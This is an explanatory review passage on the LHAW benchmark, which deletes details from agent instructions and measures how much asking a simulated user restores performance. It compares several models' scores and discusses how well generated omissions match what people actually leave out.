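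In the first phase, a language model divides each instruction into pieces that could be removed, and sorts them into four kinds. A request to "write the summary" leaves the goal unclear, because it doesn't specify what to summarise or at what length. "List top customers" lacks a constraint, the rule for what counts as "top". "Use the latest dataset" lacks an input, and "Send the report to the team" lacks context, since there may be several teams. The model also gives each piece two scores, either 0, 0.5 or 1. One estimates how critical the piece is and the other how easily an agent could guess it. The program then ranks the pieces by

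priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

In the second phase, the program writes incomplete versions. It can delete a piece, replace it with something vague such as "the file", or use a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". Each version in the published set has one or two pieces deleted. Pu and colleagues found that vague replacements can be particularly difficult. An agent that reads "the file" may confidently choose one, but it may ask if the instruction has a gap.

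The third phase tests whether the missing piece matters. An agent attempts each version several times, and the program compares how the attempts end:

| Class | Result without the missing piece | Versions in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt fails | 121 |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeed, but they end differently | 94 |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeds | 70 |

These are the 285 published versions, which Pu and colleagues call variants. They also discard versions where the deletion created a different task. If someone shortens "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users", the agent can follow the new instruction exactly and still fail the original check. The same happens if "bring the red mug" becomes "bring a mug". A language model judges whether the agent has completed such a new task. REI-Bench needed a check like this for rewrites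 that changed what the speaker wanted.

### When a missing detail matters

LHAW defines incompleteness by what happens after a request is given, rather than by its wording. If a request leaves out a file's location and the agent can list the folder and find the only suitable file, the omission is harmless. In MCP-Atlas, models still completed 75% to 92% of tasks when the request lacked a piece of context, compared with 31% to 37% when it lacked a constraint. The first range is imprecise because only 12 versions seem to have had missing context.

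Chance also affects which category an omission falls into. Suppose an agent reads "bring the mug", sees three mugs, and picks one at random in each of three attempts. The probability that it fails all three times is (2/3)³, or about 30%, and the omission would then count as outcome-critical. The probability that it succeeds all three times is (1/3)³, or about 4%, and the omission would then count as benign. Otherwise, the omission would count as divergent. More attempts would help separate details the agent can infer from those it guessed correctly by chance.

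A class can also reflect the difficulty of the original task. On the tasks selected from TheAgentCompany, the five models completed only 54% to 69% even with the full instructions and three attempts. If an agent would have failed anyway, its failure after a deletion doesn't show that the missing piece was critical. The MCP-Atlas tasks avoid more of this problem, because Pu and colleagues kept only those that all three of their reference models had completed.

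"Benign" means that the agents' guesses satisfied the benchmark's check. An agent in someone's home might guess that "make coffee" means black coffee and match the stored goal, but annoy an owner who takes milk. The classification is only as accurate as the stored goal's description of what the person cares about.

### How much asking restores

Pu and colleagues then gave agents a tool to question a simulated user. This user is a language model that has the original instruction and the deleted pieces. It answers questions about those pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgment about anything else.

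The five models were among the strongest available when the study began. The scores below are for MCP-Atlas and show the percentage of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Full instruction | Detail missing | Detail missing, can ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% |
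| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |

(Another table in the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro a gain of 31 points from asking, instead of 26.)

The drop from the first column to the second mostly reflects how Pu and colleagues assembled the set. Half of the MCP-Atlas versions are outcome-critical, meaning agents had already failed them every time, and an agent had completed each of the others at least once. A score near 50% was therefore likely from the start, so the drop doesn't show how much an ordinary omission would hurt performance.

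The gain from asking is more informative, because Pu and colleagues didn't select tasks according to whether questions helped. On MCP-Atlas, asking restored 43% to 67% of each model's lost performance. But the scores also overstate how well guessing works, because they count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent that picks at random among three mugs has about a 70% chance of bringing the right one at least once in three attempts.

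On the other two benchmarks, asking usually helped less. The models gained four to seven points on TheAgentCompany. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and didn't improve. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet its score for partial progress rose by seven points when the tool was available. That change can't have come from the answers, so some of the other small gains may be noise too.

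The simulated user could have supplied every deleted detail, so the remaining losses on MCP-Atlas must have other causes. Sometimes the agents didn't ask. When they did, their questions were often poor, mainly because they packed several into one, according to a language model that reviewed the exchanges. Among attempts in which the agent asked questions, the reviewing model judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessarily in 38% and misinterpreted the reply in 30%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%.

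Pu and colleagues also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about the user's availability. This changed both the number of questions and the gain in partial progress over 300 attempts:

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

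The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, or about 20 completed tasks over 300 attempts, which is roughly a third of a task per question. The next 80 added 2.3 points, or less than a tenth of a task per question. If V is the value of a completed task, as in the three-mug example, those 80 questions were worth asking only if the time and irritation each one caused the user amounted to less than about V/12.

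Sonnet also distinguished, to some extent, between details that mattered and details that didn't. It asked about once per attempt when the missing detail was outcome-critical and the supervisor was waiting, and about once every five attempts when the detail was benign and the executive was busy. The methods tested on AmbiK asked at nearly the same rate whether or not they needed an answer.

Ambig-SWE, another test based on software tasks, also found that models struggle to tell complete requests from incomplete ones. But the models did better on incomplete requests when they interacted with the user.

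### When there is no stored answer

When a program makes a task incomplete by deleting a detail, a question about that detail always has an exact answer, because the complete task included it. But a person who says "bring me the mug" may not have decided which one and, if asked, might say "one of the nice ones" or "whatever's clean".

The value of asking depends on the answer. Suppose the agent can ask "Which one?" about three equally likely mugs, and V is the value of success. An exact answer raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1, so the question is worth up to 2V/3. If the answer rules out only one mug, the chance rises to 1/2 and the question is worth up to V/6, a quarter as much. If the person doesn't mind which mug they get, asking gains nothing. An agent trained only with exact answers may therefore ask too often.

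People can also change their minds, for example after noticing a chip in the rim of the green cup. Neither Ask-to-Act nor LHAW tests this, because their simulated users wait for questions and don't interrupt or correct the agent.

A program could imitate some of this behaviour. The Persian dataset's simulated user can answer that it doesn't know, and InterruptBench's user revises requirements while the agent is working. A generator could also store a set of acceptable mugs instead of one, or a second goal that replaces the first halfway through the task. Its designers would need evidence from people to decide how often simulated users should be undecided and when they should change their minds.

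The generator also determines which details go missing. In Ask-to-Act, the missing detail always concerns which object to fetch. LHAW removes a wider range of details, but its four categories came from a review of 33 office tasks that noted which missing information made agents fail or diverge. Its ranking formula then gives higher priority to details that are critical and hard to guess, and zero priority to details that anyone could guess.

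People seem to do nearly the opposite. According to the theory of common ground, speakers leave out what the listener can work out, so they should most often omit the details that are easiest to guess. LHAW's choice makes sense for a difficult test, since harmless omissions would reveal little about whether an agent can recover missing information. But an agent trained this way to handle everyday requests could learn to see a serious gap in every short sentence. The benign versions in the final set reduce this risk, but their share comes from a target that Pu and colleagues chose.

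### Fitting generated omissions to people

Researchers could measure what people leave out of instructions and how they answer questions, then adjust the generator's deletions and simulated user to match. In future work, Pu and colleagues plan to validate LHAW against ambiguity in instructions that people have written.

*Simulating User Agents for Embodied Conversational-AI* (2024) takes a step in this direction by using a language model to simulate the instructor in TEACh. At each moment, the model can watch the robot or speak, either to answer a question or to intervene. The researchers tried prompting it without examples, prompting it with examples, and training it further on TEACh's recorded conversations, then compared its behaviour with those conversations. The simulated instructor reached an F-measure of 42% at imitating people's speaking behaviour. Like the score for IGLU's questions,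 this measure combines precision and recall.

That is not a close match, but it's unclear how close a match is possible, since two Commanders watching the same Follower would probably speak at different moments too. A simulated user could also speak at slightly different times and still give equally useful answers. Its effect on training would be easier to judge by training agents with it and then testing them with real people.

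Fitting a generator to the details people omit requires a different record. The generator could delete colours, directions and other details as often as IGLU's annotators asked about them, but those questions cover only the gaps that a reader noticed and chose to ask about. In the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, people often asked for clarification when they were uncertain about the task but hardly ever when a reference was ambiguous. Language models did the reverse. A generator fitted to people's questions would therefore produce too few requests with ambiguous references, such as "bring the mug", which are the only kind in Ask-to-Act.

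TEACh could help avoid this problem because it contains both the complete task shown on the Commander's screen and the messages the Commander typed. Comparing the two would show which details people left out, including those the Follower filled in without asking. The omission rates would still need adjusting to represent instructions given at home, since TEACh's guidelines influenced what Commanders left out.
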